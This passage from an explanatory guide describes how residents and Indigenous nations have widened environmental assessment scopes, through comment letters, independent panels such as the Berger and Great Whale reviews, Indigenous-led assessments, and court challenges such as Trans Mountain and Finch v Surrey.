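6. For each change, list the other possible causes, such as an earlier letter from someone else, a staff review, a new law or a redesign by the company. Use dates to rule them out where possible.

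The letter from Mill Lane, the invented village beside a proposed gravel quarry, shows why the requests need separate traces. Suppose the documents show the following:

| Request | Before the letter | Final scope | Analysis | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of pumping on household wells | Absent | Added | Pumping test near the wells | Company must replace any lost supply | Consequential widening |
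| Estimate for a dry year | Absent | Added | One sentence, no estimate | No change | Added but not analysed |
| Effects for ten years after closure | Absent | Absent, no reason given | None | No change | Refused without reasons |
| Comparison with a shallower pit | In the company's application | Included | Full comparison | Agency chooses the shallower pit | Already planned |

The company had proposed the shallower pit before the residents wrote, so they can't claim it, though it looks like their greatest success. They can fairly claim the protection of their wells, provided that no other law already required the company to replace lost supplies. The dry-year estimate is the easiest to misjudge, because a reader who saw it in the final scope and stopped there would count it as a success. A good way to check such additions is to ask what result could have changed the agency's conclusion, because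 if none could have, the agency has only mentioned the matter.

The rules of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, already provide categories for classifying responses to comments on a draft. The agency may modify the alternatives, develop new ones, extend the analysis, correct a fact, or explain why the comment needs no further response. A new alternative or an extended analysis may widen the assessment's scope, while a corrected fact changes a finding.

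Duplicates can distort a count, so three hundred copies of one letter should count as one request and, if it succeeds, one success. The number of senders is still worth recording, given what happened at NorthMet. Agencies also tend to answer similar letters together, and a shared answer can miss a detail that only one letter contained. *Reproductions of Comments on the Draft EIS* (2019), published by Utah's transport department (UDOT) for a highway project, directs five of the eight comments numbered 189 to 196 to the same section of the responses.

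A final rule that covers the same topic as a comment is weak evidence that the comment influenced it. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on proposed US regulations, used a language model to sort 1,000 matches between a comment, a proposed provision and a final one. In 35 per cent, the comment and the final text dealt with the same topic but nothing suggested that one had influenced the other. In 14 per cent, the final rule had adopted phrasing from the comment, and a human checker confirmed four-fifths of those labels. Even adopted phrasing may not change the substance of a rule. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that US agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of substance.

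An estimate of how often requests succeed should start with all the letters, or a random sample of them, and track failed requests as carefully as successful ones. Someone who starts with the changes and looks for matching comments will usually find them, because on a controversial project somebody has asked for almost everything.

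## Giving the scope to an independent panel or to the affected community

When a resident submits a scope request, the agency or company that receives it still makes the decision. Governments sometimes give that decision to an independent panel. The panel may interpret terms of reference that the government has written, or it may write its own instructions for the proponent's study. An affected community can also run its own assessment, choosing the questions and reaching its own verdict.

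The case for letting the regulator set the scope rests on an early failure. According to Mulvihill, studies in the first decade of environmental assessment tried to cover "everything under the sun" and left decision-makers no better informed. Assessors introduced scoping to focus the studies, and since then it has mainly narrowed them. Open scoping can instead redefine the problem, but only if the terms of reference leave room for that, which depends largely on who writes and interprets them.

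### The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry

In 1974, Canadian Arctic Gas Pipeline wanted to pipe Alaskan and Canadian gas south across federal land in Yukon and the Northwest Territories. On March 21, the federal cabinet appointed Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, to report on the conditions it should attach to any right-of-way. He was to consider the pipeline's social, environmental and economic impact "regionally", along with the government's 1972 guidelines for northern pipelines. The cabinet also let him set his own procedure, summon witnesses and compel people to produce documents.

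Berger began by asking how he should run the inquiry. *Preliminary Materials* (Knowles and Waddell, 1975) reprints edited transcripts of the hearings he held on this in April and May 1974, along with his rulings. Both editors worked on the material from the inquiry's side, and Waddell was one of its lawyers. The Indian Brotherhood of the Northwest Territories asked for informal meetings in every community along the valley, and for money to hire Indigenous field officers who would explain the project beforehand. The Metis Association asked for technical advisers to help it assess the "mountain of material" from Arctic Gas, and for studies of subjects that Indigenous communities thought others had neglected. Both organisations opposed any pipeline until Canada had settled Indigenous land claims.

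Arctic Gas replied that land claims were outside the terms of reference. It argued that Berger could consider only conditions that the company itself would carry out, and that the company could not settle a land claim. Berger rejected this on July 12, 1974, writing, "I take no narrow view of my terms of reference." The order required him to study the pipeline's social impact, so he had to hear the argument that the government should settle the claims first, whether or not the argument was right. He ruled on the other disputed matters at the same time.

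| Matter | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settling land claims before any right-of-way | Included | The order covered social impact, which went beyond the company's own duties |
| A later oil pipeline on the same route | Included | The guidelines treated the valley as a transport corridor |
| Gas fields, and the smaller pipelines that gather the gas | Included | Obviously part of the pipeline system |
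| Dams on the Great Bear River to power the pumping stations | Included if anyone seriously considered building them | They would exist to serve the pipeline |
| Other ways of transporting the gas | Included only where they helped to set conditions | Evidence had to serve the inquiry's purpose |
| Gas producers' profits, and a share of them for northern social services | Excluded | Parliament decides taxes and royalties |
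| Effects on the national economy | Excluded, except for their effects on the North | The order said "regionally" |

Berger treated the gas fields differently from how the National Energy Board later treated the Trans Mountain tankers. He included the gas fields and gathering lines in his inquiry even though other companies would have owned them. He told commission counsel, the lawyer responsible for assembling the inquiry's evidence, to get the facts from the producers, by subpoena if necessary.

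The Canadian Arctic Resources Committee, an environmental group, had raised the issues of the dams and the producers' profits. It won on the dams and lost on the profits, but it got a reasoned answer on each before the main hearings began. Berger was interpreting the scope more than widening it. The order did not mention gas fields or land claims, but its wording was loose enough to include them, and another judge might have read it as Arctic Gas did.

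The formal hearings, with expert witnesses and cross-examination, began in March 1975. Each main participant had to list the relevant studies it held, and the others could ask to see them. Indigenous organisations had wanted the community hearings to come first, but Berger held them alongside the formal ones so that people in the villages could respond to the experts. The public broadcaster agreed to air summaries in English and six Indigenous languages. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission*, people in 35 communities testified between April 1975 and November 1976.

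Through the inquiry, the federal government paid for Indigenous and environmental groups, the territory's municipalities and its chamber of commerce to take part and do research. The timing of the funding mattered as well as the amount. The Resources Committee had warned Berger that the academics and students it needed would take other summer work unless it could settle its plans within three or four weeks.

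According to Abele, Berger's two main recommendations were never to build a pipeline along Yukon's northern coast and not to build one in the Mackenzie Valley for ten years. Neither is a condition that Arctic Gas could have carried out, so Berger would have struggled to justify either under the company's reading of his terms. His ruling on scope therefore probably shaped his findings, although it is harder to say which of the added matters led to which recommendation.

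Abele writes that later regulatory processes had narrower mandates than Berger's inquiry, even though their designers took his practices into account. Mulvihill and Baker (2001), in *Ambitious and restrictive scoping*, also found that improvements carried over only unevenly from one assessment in northern Canada to the next. An inquiry's broad interpretation of its terms applies only to that inquiry, and the government writes the terms for the next one.

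### The Great Whale hydroelectric project

The panels for the Great Whale project had more control over the scope than Berger did, because they wrote the instructions for the proponent's study. In 1990 Hydro-Québec, a power utility, revived a plan to dam the Great Whale River in northern Québec, where Cree and Inuit people live. Its earlier La Grande project, in the same region, had gone ahead without a formal public assessment.

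The main account is Mulvihill's 1997 doctoral thesis, *Environmental Assessment and Viable Interdependence*. He worked for one of the review bodies and helped draft the guidelines, so his praise for them is somewhat less reliable and his criticisms are perhaps more telling.

The first dispute was about whether there would be a full review. A coalition led by Cree leaders fought for almost two years to secure one and to stop the authorities from splitting the project into parts and reviewing them separately. In late 1991 the federal and Québec governments agreed on a joint public review. Three panels did the scoping together, one for the Inuit region, one for the Cree region and one for the federal government. The Inuit region's government and Québec each appointed four members of that region's panel, and Québec appointed the chair with the regional government's approval. Affected people shared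 control of the scope but did not hold a majority.

The panels began their hearings in northern communities in January 1992 and later continued them in Montréal. Over 23 days, about 250 people spoke, and the panels received 94 written briefs. They published draft guidelines in April, received about 500 pages of comments, and issued the final guidelines in September.

At the hearings, the panels asked people to say what Hydro-Québec should study and to leave for later whether the project was justified. Many talked about justification anyway. Others, especially elders, described the clothes they used to sew or the tents they had lived in, or warned against destroying the land. This testimony is hard to turn into an instruction for an impact study. Mulvihill notes that nobody had planned for the work of interpreting it when forming the panels, though he thinks the panels and their staff made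 a remarkable effort.

Makivik Corporation, the political organisation of the Québec Inuit, asked the panels to recognise social and abstract things as valued parts of the environment. Its examples included relative silence in the bush, freedom to travel at will, and the bond with a piece of land that comes from knowing an ancestor is buried there. It also expected different groups to value the same thing differently. Where they did, it wanted Hydro-Québec to either justify the values it had chosen or submit a separate analysis for each group.

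The final guidelines reflect these suggestions. They required Hydro-Québec to justify the project, take account of different cultures' ideas of the environment, and write a study that northern readers could understand. The Great Whale panels thus widened both the range of harms to be assessed and the criteria. Mulvihill compares their guidelines with the 1989 federal guidelines for a uranium mine at Kiggavik, also on Indigenous land use areas, which asked the company in general terms to "make use of local knowledge".

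The review bodies had begun checking Hydro-Québec's study against the guidelines when Premier Jacques Parizeau withdrew the project in 1994. The second round of hearings, at which the public would have examined the study, never took place. The project had attracted bad publicity abroad for years, and Mulvihill attributes the withdrawal to a provincial policy decision, so the guidelines should not be credited with stopping the dams. By the four-question test, affected people asked for matters outside the usual scope and got them into the instructions, but nobody publicly tested whether Hydro-Québec had analysed them properly.

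Mulvihill's main criticism is that Hydro-Québec and the people at the hearings hardly engaged with each other. They spoke in turn to the panels, and the basic disagreement about what the river was for remained unresolved.

### Assessments run by Indigenous nations

Even a sympathetic panel has to translate what a community values into its own categories, and the translation can leave out what matters most to the community. *Operationalizing Indigenous Impact Assessment* (Sankey, Scott and Tanguay, 2023) gives the example of the proposed Prosperity Mine in British Columbia. The company offered to make up for the loss of a lake's fish by moving them to another lake. That could preserve the stock, but the Tsilhqot'in, whose lake it was, valued those fish as part of their history and as food from that place, so the transfer would not replace what they would lose. Dividing an assessment by discipline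 can also leave things out. If archaeologists study heritage and biologists study plants, neither may examine a berry patch that families have used for generations.

Sankey and colleagues define an Indigenous-led assessment partly by who sets the scope. The nation decides what to study, how to collect the data, which values to protect and what would justify approval or refusal. The nation finishes the assessment before it consents to anything. The federal assessment agency paid for the research, and some of the contributors had worked on the assessments that the research describes.

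Their example with the clearest legal force is the Squamish Nation's assessment of a liquefied natural gas plant on Howe Sound, in British Columbia. Woodfibre LNG Limited proposed the plant in 2013, and FortisBC proposed to expand the pipeline that would supply it. The site had housed a pulp mill for about a century and, before that, a Squamish village. The Nation doubted that the provincial and federal assessments could judge the effects on its rights and title, so in 2014 it decided to develop its own.

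Sankey and colleagues argue that Canadian law gives Indigenous nations no true power of consent. The Squamish got theirs by contract, through private agreements with the companies:

1. In June 2015, the Nation set out 25 conditions for the project.
2. In July, Woodfibre publicly accepted the 13 that applied to it, as Pique Newsmagazine's *Squamish Nation grants environmental certificate to Woodfibre LNG* reported. The rest concerned FortisBC and the province.
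3. On October 14, the Nation's council approved an assessment agreement and issued an environmental certificate.

Chief Ian Campbell told Pique Newsmagazine that this was "not an endorsement of the project" and that the agreement was a tool for enforcing the conditions. Woodfibre LNG (2015) listed four of the conditions. The Nation has a direct say in the plant's cooling technology and helps manage the environmental plans. Gas carriers travelling to the plant may not refuel in Howe Sound, and the company may not expand its operations without Squamish consent.

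It is less clear which topics the Nation added to the scope. The province's own certificate also has 25 separate conditions, which cover marine water, fish and wildlife, according to Woodfibre LNG's *Regulatory Overview*. All three assessments may well have covered cooling water. The requirement for consent to expansion is easier to attribute to the Squamish, because it concerns who makes future decisions about the plant.

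The evidence on the plant's design comes from interested parties. *How Squamish Nation supports Woodfibre LNG*, a blog post by the First Nations Natural Gas Alliance, which favours gas development, quotes the company crediting the Squamish process with "many improvements". One was the choice of electric compressors, which removed the need for two gas turbines. The company also had another reason to choose them, since it advertises the plant as net-zero.

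A government bulletin is better evidence that the agreement has lasted. In November 2025, when Woodfibre wanted a second floating camp for its construction workers, the B.C. Environmental Assessment Office (2025) said that the change needed approval from the Squamish Nation as well as the province and the federal agency. The three regulators had reviewed the request jointly.

Woodfibre may have signed partly for a good relationship with the Nation and partly to reduce its legal risk. Canadian governments must consult Indigenous nations whose rights a project may harm, and a court can overturn an approval if the consultation was inadequate, as later happened with Trans Mountain. A signed agreement lowers that risk for the company.

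Other nations have relied on different sources of authority. In 2015 the Stk'emlúpsemc te Secwepemc Nation pressed British Columbia into agreeing to coordinate the government's assessment of the proposed Ajax copper and gold mine near Kamloops with the Nation's own. In Nunavut, a review board gives Inuit substantial opportunities to take part, but the federal government makes the final decision, and Sankey and colleagues decline to call that process Indigenous-led. Canada's 2019 Impact Assessment Act requires the federal government to consider an assessment by an Indigenous governing body but does not require the government to follow it.

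### Delay, representation and governments that ignore the result

A fair objection to these arrangements is that they take time. An inquiry confined to Arctic Gas's main pipeline would surely have been quicker and cheaper than one that visited 35 communities. But deciding the scope took only a small part of that time. Berger ruled on it 16 weeks after his appointment, and the Great Whale panels took under eight months to decide theirs, after a dispute of almost two years over whether there would be a proper review. The Squamish issued their certificate about two years after the companies filed their proposals.

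Wide scopes did not have to produce unreadable documents. The Great Whale panels considered writing "encyclopedic" guidelines but decided against it, because experience suggested that long lists of requirements lead to long studies that never answer the basic questions. Their guidelines ran to about 100 pages but still contained 634 separate requirements.

A harder problem is whether the people who speak for a community represent it. In 1974 Jo Macquarrie, the director of a mental health association, told Berger that Indigenous organisations did not always represent the whole population and that everyone else needed a full chance to speak. Berger's community hearings were a reasonable answer because people could speak for themselves. An assessment that ends in a vote by a nation's council depends more on how well the council represents the nation's members.

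A community's leaders may also gain from the project. In 2018 the Squamish Nation reached agreements that included payments of about $226 million (REMI Network) and the transfer of nine parcels of land (BOE Report, 2018). When the council issued its certificate three years earlier, it could presumably have foreseen some benefit. Governments that expect tax revenue from a project have a similar conflict of interest.

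In northern Ontario, two First Nations have become the official proponents of roads towards a mining area called the Ring of Fire. Their territories overlap with those of neighbouring communities, and people there dispute who may consent and whose law applies. For a neighbouring community, the proponent still controls the assessment.

*Beyond participation and distribution* (Blue, Bronson and Lajoie-O'Malley, 2022) describes a tension between letting a community define the problem and the state's duty to decide in the interest of the broad public, and recommends more research on the trade-off. Letting the community add questions but not remove anyone else's would reduce the tension. At Woodfibre, the Squamish assessment ran alongside the provincial and federal ones, so people outside the Nation still had the government assessments. A community assessment that replaced the government's would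 need much stronger safeguards for people outside the community.

In most of these cases, governments could ignore the result. Berger could only report to a minister, and the Great Whale review would have ended at least partly in advice to government administrators. The Squamish conditions are different because the companies had agreed to them.

### Funding, control of the questions and the need for consent

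Funding helps people present evidence on the subjects within a scope, but it does not determine which subjects are included. In the Trans Mountain case, most of the money came too late to change the main boundary of the scope. In the Mackenzie Valley, money for experts and field officers was more useful because Berger was willing to hear evidence on land claims and gas fields. Without the money, he might have included those subjects and then heard little about them except from the companies and the government.

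In both panel cases, control of the questions widened the scope more than any other factor. Berger and the Great Whale panels could add a matter over the proponent's objection, and did so before the main analysis began. Even a sympathetic panel is limited by the wording of its terms, as Berger found with the word "regionally". People negotiating over a new panel should therefore argue about that wording as well as the panel's members.

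The Squamish conditions were effective mainly because Woodfibre needed the nation's consent. Once the company had agreed to be bound by them, it could not treat them as advice. But few affected groups have that leverage. Sankey and colleagues find that a nation's authority depends heavily on the legal status of the land, and a village beside a gravel quarry usually has no constitutional rights that the company must take into account. Its residents would do better to ask for a funded panel that can interpret its own terms of reference, and for a government commitment to answer the panel's recommendations in writing.

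## Challenging a scope in court

If an assessor refuses to widen a scope, affected people can sometimes ask a court to overrule the refusal. Judges can undo an approval and make a regulator redo an assessment. But they usually decide only whether the assessor set the scope lawfully, not whether the project is too dangerous.

### The steps of a challenge

The lawsuit that put the tankers back into the Trans Mountain assessment shows how a challenge works. Several First Nations, the cities of Vancouver and Burnaby, and two conservation groups brought claims, which the Federal Court of Appeal dealt with together in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018).

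1. Challengers need a decision that a court can review. Tsleil-Waututh Nation first appealed against the scoping decision itself. The court dismissed that appeal in September 2016 but left the Nation free to raise the scope again later. Six other applications attacked the National Energy Board's final report, and the court dismissed those because the report only made recommendations to the cabinet. That left the cabinet's approval of the pipeline, in November 2016.
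2. They need standing. All the applicants had taken part in the Board's hearing, and their standing was not in dispute.
3. They should have raised the objection early. Tsleil-Waututh had contested the exclusion of the tankers since 2014, so nobody could accuse it of holding the point back.
4. They have to identify a legal error. "The Board should care more about whales" is not one. "The Board misapplied the statute's definition of a project" is.
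5. The error has to be bad enough under the standard of review, which is the test for when judges may interfere. If the standard is correctness, the judges work out the answer for themselves. If it is reasonableness, they leave a decision alone as long as the facts and the law can support it, even if they would have decided differently. The court reviewed the cabinet's approval for reasonableness.
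6. They ask for a remedy. Here the court quashed the approval, meaning that it cancelled it, and sent the matter back.

The first step took the most time because Tsleil-Waututh had to wait for the whole hearing, the Board's report and the cabinet's decision before it could get a ruling, in August 2018, on a choice the Board had made in April 2014. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright pointed out that companies may want a narrow scope because it makes the review faster, but a court may reject that scope at the very end, which adds delay and cost. This risk gives companies a reason to accept a wider scope early, so the threat of a lawsuit may change some assessments that never reach a court.

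### How the tanker argument won

Canada's 2012 assessment statute defined a project as certain listed activities plus "any physical activity that is incidental" to them. Both sides agreed that the central issue was whether the tankers were incidental to the pipeline. The court regarded this as a mixed question of law and fact that depended heavily on evidence. Courts normally give regulators some deference on such questions.

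The Board lost this advantage by giving no reasons. In court, the federal government suggested the Board's reason was that the tankers accompanied the pipeline but were not a major part of the project, and so were not incidental to it. The judges found it difficult to infer that the Board had ever thought so, and they also rejected the Board's own later explanation that it did not regulate shipping.

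The federal assessment agency had published five criteria for deciding what is incidental, and the Board had not discussed them. One was whether the company could "direct or influence" the activity. The evidence suggested that Trans Mountain could, because it could refuse to load any tanker it had not approved, and the Board itself had told the company to set minimum standards for the tugs that escort loaded tankers. The tankers also mattered to the project's purpose, since up to 71 per cent of the oil in the expanded pipeline could leave by sea.

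The government and the company had a second argument. The Board had studied the tankers anyway, they said, so the cabinet knew everything it needed to know. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted part of this. Ministers did know that the ships were likely to harm the endangered killer whales. But the definition of the project also determined which question ministers had to answer. The statute gave them three options:

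- The project is not likely to cause significant environmental harm.
- It is likely to cause significant harm, but the harm is justified in the circumstances.
- It is likely to cause significant harm, and the harm is not justified.

Because the tankers were not counted as part of the project, the cabinet could choose the first option and did not have to justify the harm to the whales. It also lacked a full list of feasible ways to protect the whales, because the Board had considered only measures within its own powers. The cabinet, which would make the final decision, had wider powers.

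Most of the other complaints in the case failed. Burnaby objected that nobody could cross-examine the company's witnesses, but the court accepted written questions as a fair substitute in a hearing with 400 intervenors, who had asked the company more than 15,000 such questions. The Coldwater Indian Band argued that the Board should have considered a different pipeline route to protect the band's aquifer. The court replied that the Board had ordered a groundwater study and could still move the route after seeing the results. British Columbia's attorney general argued that the cabinet had failed to consider the risk that spills posed to the province, but the court pointed to the passages where the cabinet had considered it.

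In each of these failed claims, the authorities had addressed the matter in some way, but the challengers thought they had done so badly. Judges are reluctant to interfere in such disputes, which are mostly about procedure or findings. The tanker claim differed because the challengers could point to a statutory definition and to something the Board had left out of it.

### Why courts send assessments back

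The judges told the Board to reconsider "on a principled basis" whether the tankers were incidental to the pipeline, and then to apply the species-protection law and review its recommendation accordingly. They did not themselves rule that the tankers were incidental or would do too much harm.

Courts usually stop at this point for two reasons. Regulators have staff who can judge a model of an oil spill or underwater noise, while judges mostly work from the written record of another body's hearing. The legislature has also given the decision to a regulator, a council or a cabinet. Environmental assessment laws generally require that body to study the harm before deciding, but allow it to approve a harmful project. A judge who finds an assessment incomplete can therefore order a better one, but usually has no legal rule for deciding how much harm is too much.

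A successful challenger should therefore expect the same body to reconsider the same project and perhaps approve it again, as happened in the Trans Mountain case. In September 2018 the cabinet told the Board to take the environmental effects of the shipping into account, which went further than the court had. On October 12 the Board added the ships to the project, but only as far as the 12-nautical-mile limit of Canada's territorial sea. The Board finished the reassessment by February 22, 2019.

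Besides reversing its conclusion because of the whales, the Board found that greenhouse gases from the ships were likely to be significant, according to the Canada Gazette. It also found that a worst-case oil spill was unlikely but would have significant effects. On June 18, 2019, less than ten months after the judgment, the cabinet approved the pipeline again, with 156 conditions. This time it chose the second of the three options, that the harm was significant but justified in the circumstances. By then the federal government owned the pipeline, so ministers were weighing the harm against the benefits of their own government's project.

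Two of the successful challengers, Living Oceans Society and the Raincoast Conservation Foundation, were not satisfied with the reassessment. In *National Energy Board's TransMountain Assessment "Justifies" Impacts on Southern Resident Killer Whales*, Living Oceans Society (2019) reported that intervenors thought it still fell short. The two groups had argued in court that the species law requires enforceable and effective measures, and their concern about enforcement was reasonable. The Board addressed its 16 recommendations on shipping to the cabinet because Trans Mountain could not carry them out. The cabinet undertook to implement all of them, but a government's undertaking is harder to enforce than a condition in a company's permit.

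Still, the lawsuit made the government explain publicly why it was going ahead despite the harm to the whales. In 2016, it had been able to avoid explaining this.

### Emissions from the Horse Hill oil wells

The Canadian judges found fault with the Board's reasoning and left the Board to decide the scope again, whereas the UK Supreme Court decided the scope itself in a case about oil wells in southern England.

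Horse Hill Developments wanted to extract oil from six wells near Horley, in Surrey, over 20 years. A project of that size must have an environmental impact assessment. Before starting the assessment, the company asked Surrey County Council for a scoping opinion. The council replied that the company should assess "the global warming potential of the oil and gas that would be produced", according to *Overview of Finch judgment and its implications*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. The firm adds that the wells were expected to yield more than 3.3 million tonnes of oil in the final phase.

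The company left out the greenhouse gases from burning the oil elsewhere, arguing that the assessment should cover only those released inside the site boundary. The council accepted the argument, despite its own scoping opinion, and granted permission in September 2019.

The case does not fit neatly into the four-question test for widening, because the council had already included the emissions in its scoping opinion without a lawsuit. Sarah Finch, a local resident who sued on behalf of the Weald Action Group, was trying to restore them. Anyone who gets a matter into a scoping opinion should therefore check the finished study against it, since the council here did not enforce its own request.

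In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), Finch won in the UK Supreme Court by three votes to two after losing in two lower courts. The judges at the different levels disagreed about both the answer and the kind of question they were answering.

The High Court treated the legal scope of the assessment as a question of law and held that the emissions fell outside it. A majority of the Court of Appeal thought the question called for judgement, so one council could reasonably include the emissions and another leave them out. This would have made a challenge very difficult, because Finch would have had to show that no reasonable council could agree with Surrey. All five Supreme Court judges rejected that approach. They thought it unreasonable to read the law in a way that made opposite answers to the same question equally valid.

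The three judges in the majority then treated the matter as a question of cause and effect. The UK regulations, which implement a European directive, require an assessment to cover a project's significant effects, both "direct and indirect". Both sides agreed that the oil would inevitably be refined and burned, and that an established method existed for estimating the emissions. The council had submitted such an estimate as evidence. The majority held that, on those facts, the emissions could only be effects of the project.

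The location of the emissions did not matter, since indirect effects often occur elsewhere. *Finch v Surrey County Council memo of judgment*, by Finch's solicitors Leigh Day, also highlights the reasoning that the company does control these emissions in one important sense, because nobody can burn the oil if the company does not extract it.

A common objection to wide scopes is that they have no natural end. The High Court judge had worried that assessment would become unworkable if a steelworks had to assess the emissions of every car and aircraft made from its steel. The UK Supreme Court replied that steel has many possible uses, so an assessor might reasonably decide that no meaningful estimate is possible, whereas oil from Horse Hill had one overwhelmingly predictable use. This distinction is sensible, but some products will fall between oil and steel, and companies will have a reason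 to argue that theirs are more like steel.

The council's supporters also relied on the UK's policy of encouraging domestic oil production. The majority held that this policy could help justify granting permission but could not justify leaving the emissions out of the study. Contesting a scope is different from contesting a decision, because even a council that is certain to approve the wells must first tell the public about their likely effects. International Law Blog's *Finch Beyond Borders* (2025) notes how much weight the majority gave to full information and public debate before the decision.

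Lord Sales, dissenting with Lord Richards, thought that a local council was the wrong body to deal with emissions from burning oil. Central government handles those through national policy, and a council that refused permission because of them would be acting on its own view of that policy. This is a reasonable concern about who should decide, but a less convincing reason to keep the figures from the council and the public, because a council can consider the emissions and still defer to national policy.

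The ruling made the permission unlawful, but it did not ban the wells or establish that every challenge to a fuel project must succeed. Much of the majority's reasoning rests on facts that both sides had accepted, so a challenger who must first prove that an effect is inevitable will have a harder case.

### The Utah railway and deference to agencies

Less than a year later, the US Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in another case about oil. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and Eagle County, in neighbouring Colorado, challenged the approval, arguing that the Board had not examined the environmental effects closely enough, including those of drilling for the oil the railway would carry and of refining it.

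A federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Board had limited its analysis too much. On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, with one justice not taking part. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that the justices found two faults in the appeals court's decision. The appeals court had misread NEPA, the US environmental assessment statute, which did not require the Board to study the effects of other projects separate from the railway in time and place. It had also failed to give the Board the substantial deference that NEPA cases require.

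The ruling on separate projects matters most when people want the review to include what happens before or after the activity the agency is approving. *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA* (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the ruling as significantly narrowing the reviews the statute requires.

The part about deference affects many more disputes. According to Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*, courts should not micromanage an agency's choices about scope, alternatives or the amount of detail if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Most of what people ask for in a scope request falls under those choices. An agency that chooses to study one dry year rather than ten, or two designs rather than four, can now expect to win if it gives a sensible reason.

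Petersen, Hill and colleagues (2025) expect the Supreme Court's new decision to have lasting effects on how courts handle NEPA cases, but the idea of deference was not new. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* traces it to *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court had already told courts to defer to agencies on which impacts to study. The law firm also quotes the new opinion's description of NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The British and Canadian judges could have agreed with that description, since they too left the final decision to the authorities, but they were much more willing to decide whether the procedure had covered the right things.

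Different facts explain some of the contrast with Horse Hill. Surrey's council was approving oil extraction, and everyone agreed that the oil would be burned. The Surface Transportation Board was approving a railway, while the drilling and refining were separate projects. A British court might also have hesitated if the amount of extra drilling had been uncertain.

Trans Mountain is harder to distinguish. It too was a transport project, and other companies would operate the tankers. But the Canadian statute expressly included incidental activities in the project, and the Board had not explained why the tankers were not incidental. The tankers would also have loaded at the project's own dock, so they were closer to the project in time and place than a distant refinery is to a railway.

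### The cases compared

The table includes Coldwater's claim about the pipeline route because it failed in the same judgment in which the tanker claim succeeded.

| Case | Matter excluded | Challenger | Legal hook | Analysis added | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans Mountain tankers, 2018 | Ships travelling to and from the terminal | First Nations and two conservation groups | Project includes any "incidental" activity | Reassessment with the ships inside the project | Approved again in 2019, with harm to whales acknowledged as significant |
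| Trans Mountain route, 2018 | A route that might better protect an aquifer | Coldwater Indian Band | Duty to consider alternative means | None from this claim; the Board had already ordered a groundwater study | Claim failed, but the route could still change |
| Horse Hill wells, 2024 | Emissions from burning the oil | A local resident, for a campaign group | "Direct and indirect" effects of the project | None by the date of the ruling, except the council's estimate in evidence | Permission held unlawful |
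| Uinta Basin railway, 2025 | Oil drilling and refining | Environmental groups and a Colorado county | General NEPA duty to study effects | None required | Supreme Court reversed the ruling in the challengers' favour |

These cases are prominent, so they cannot show how often scope challenges succeed. Only the tanker case meets all four parts of the test for consequential widening. Finch won a clearer statement of law than Tsleil-Waututh did, but a ruling that an assessment must include an effect does not itself provide the analysis of that effect.

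### Why a definition of scope helps more than a duty to consult

The Trans Mountain challengers won on both the definition of the project and the constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples, so the case allows an unusually direct comparison of the two grounds.

The duty to consult requires Canadian governments to discuss Indigenous groups' concerns in good faith and, where appropriate, to accommodate them. How much they must do depends on the strength of the group's claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. A group has no veto, and the government only has to make reasonable efforts. The Federal Court of Appeal found that the government had not made reasonable efforts in the last phase of the talks. Officials were unwilling to discuss possible flaws in the Board's findings. They wrongly believed that the cabinet could not impose extra conditions on the company, and they disclosed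 their view of the project's impact on each group too late for the groups to reply properly.

The remedy was to repeat that phase of the talks. The government appointed a retired Supreme Court judge to oversee them, and ministers held 46 meetings with more than 65 Indigenous groups. The cabinet then amended six of the pipeline's conditions, including ones on marine spills and Indigenous monitoring of construction. These were worthwhile gains that the scope ruling alone would not have produced.

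But the court stressed that consultation does not guarantee any particular outcome, so the government could have consulted perfectly and still left the tankers out of the project. Officials can fulfil their duty to consult by listening to a request to widen the scope, discussing it seriously and explaining why they disagree. But if a definition covers the matter, refusing to include it is unlawful even when officials give good reasons.

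A definition also gives judges specific wording to compare with the scope. In the Trans Mountain case, the assessment statute required the Board to include incidental activities. The pipeline statute required it to consider any matters that "appear to it" to be relevant and directly related to the pipeline, which makes the Board's opinion part of the test. If the assessment statute had been worded that way, Tsleil-Waututh would have had to argue that the Board could not reasonably have held its opinion, which is much harder than arguing that it ignored a word in the law.

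Other legal duties may also depend on how the project is defined. Once the project included the ships, the rules on alternatives and protected species applied to them, so Tsleil-Waututh didn't need a separate argument for each rule. A group relying on a duty to consult may have to raise these issues one at a time and persuade officials on each.

In the United States, the difference may be growing. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told federal courts to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reading. In its later railway ruling, the Court told them to defer to agencies' choices about how far to take a NEPA study. Courts should therefore look more closely at a claim that the statute requires a topic than at a claim that the agency should have studied it too.

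Arguing from a legal definition has risks. The conservation groups in the Trans Mountain case also relied on a rule about permits for activities that may destroy the habitat of a protected species. They lost that claim because the cabinet had approved a pipeline and had not issued a permit for any ship. The court read the law literally, which had helped the groups in their other claim. Judges may disagree about what a definition means, as they did in Finch's case, which was decided three to two, and a legislature can narrow the definition later.

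In the invented Mill Lane example, suppose the federal land agency leaves the residents' wells out of its study and approves the quarry proposed beside the lane. The residents would challenge the approval and use their dated letter to prove that they had raised the matter in time. If the agency had ignored the letter completely, they would have a reasonable argument. But if it had written two careful paragraphs explaining why existing records showed little risk, a court would probably defer to the agency, even if a hydrologist hired by the residents disagreed.

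Suppose instead that a statute required every quarry assessment to cover "all drinking-water wells within one mile". The residents could prove their case with a map. The agency's two paragraphs might be an adequate analysis of the wells, but they could no longer justify leaving them out. If the residents won, the court would most likely order the agency to study the wells and decide again, and the agency could still approve the quarry.

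## Reopening a scope after the assessment is finished

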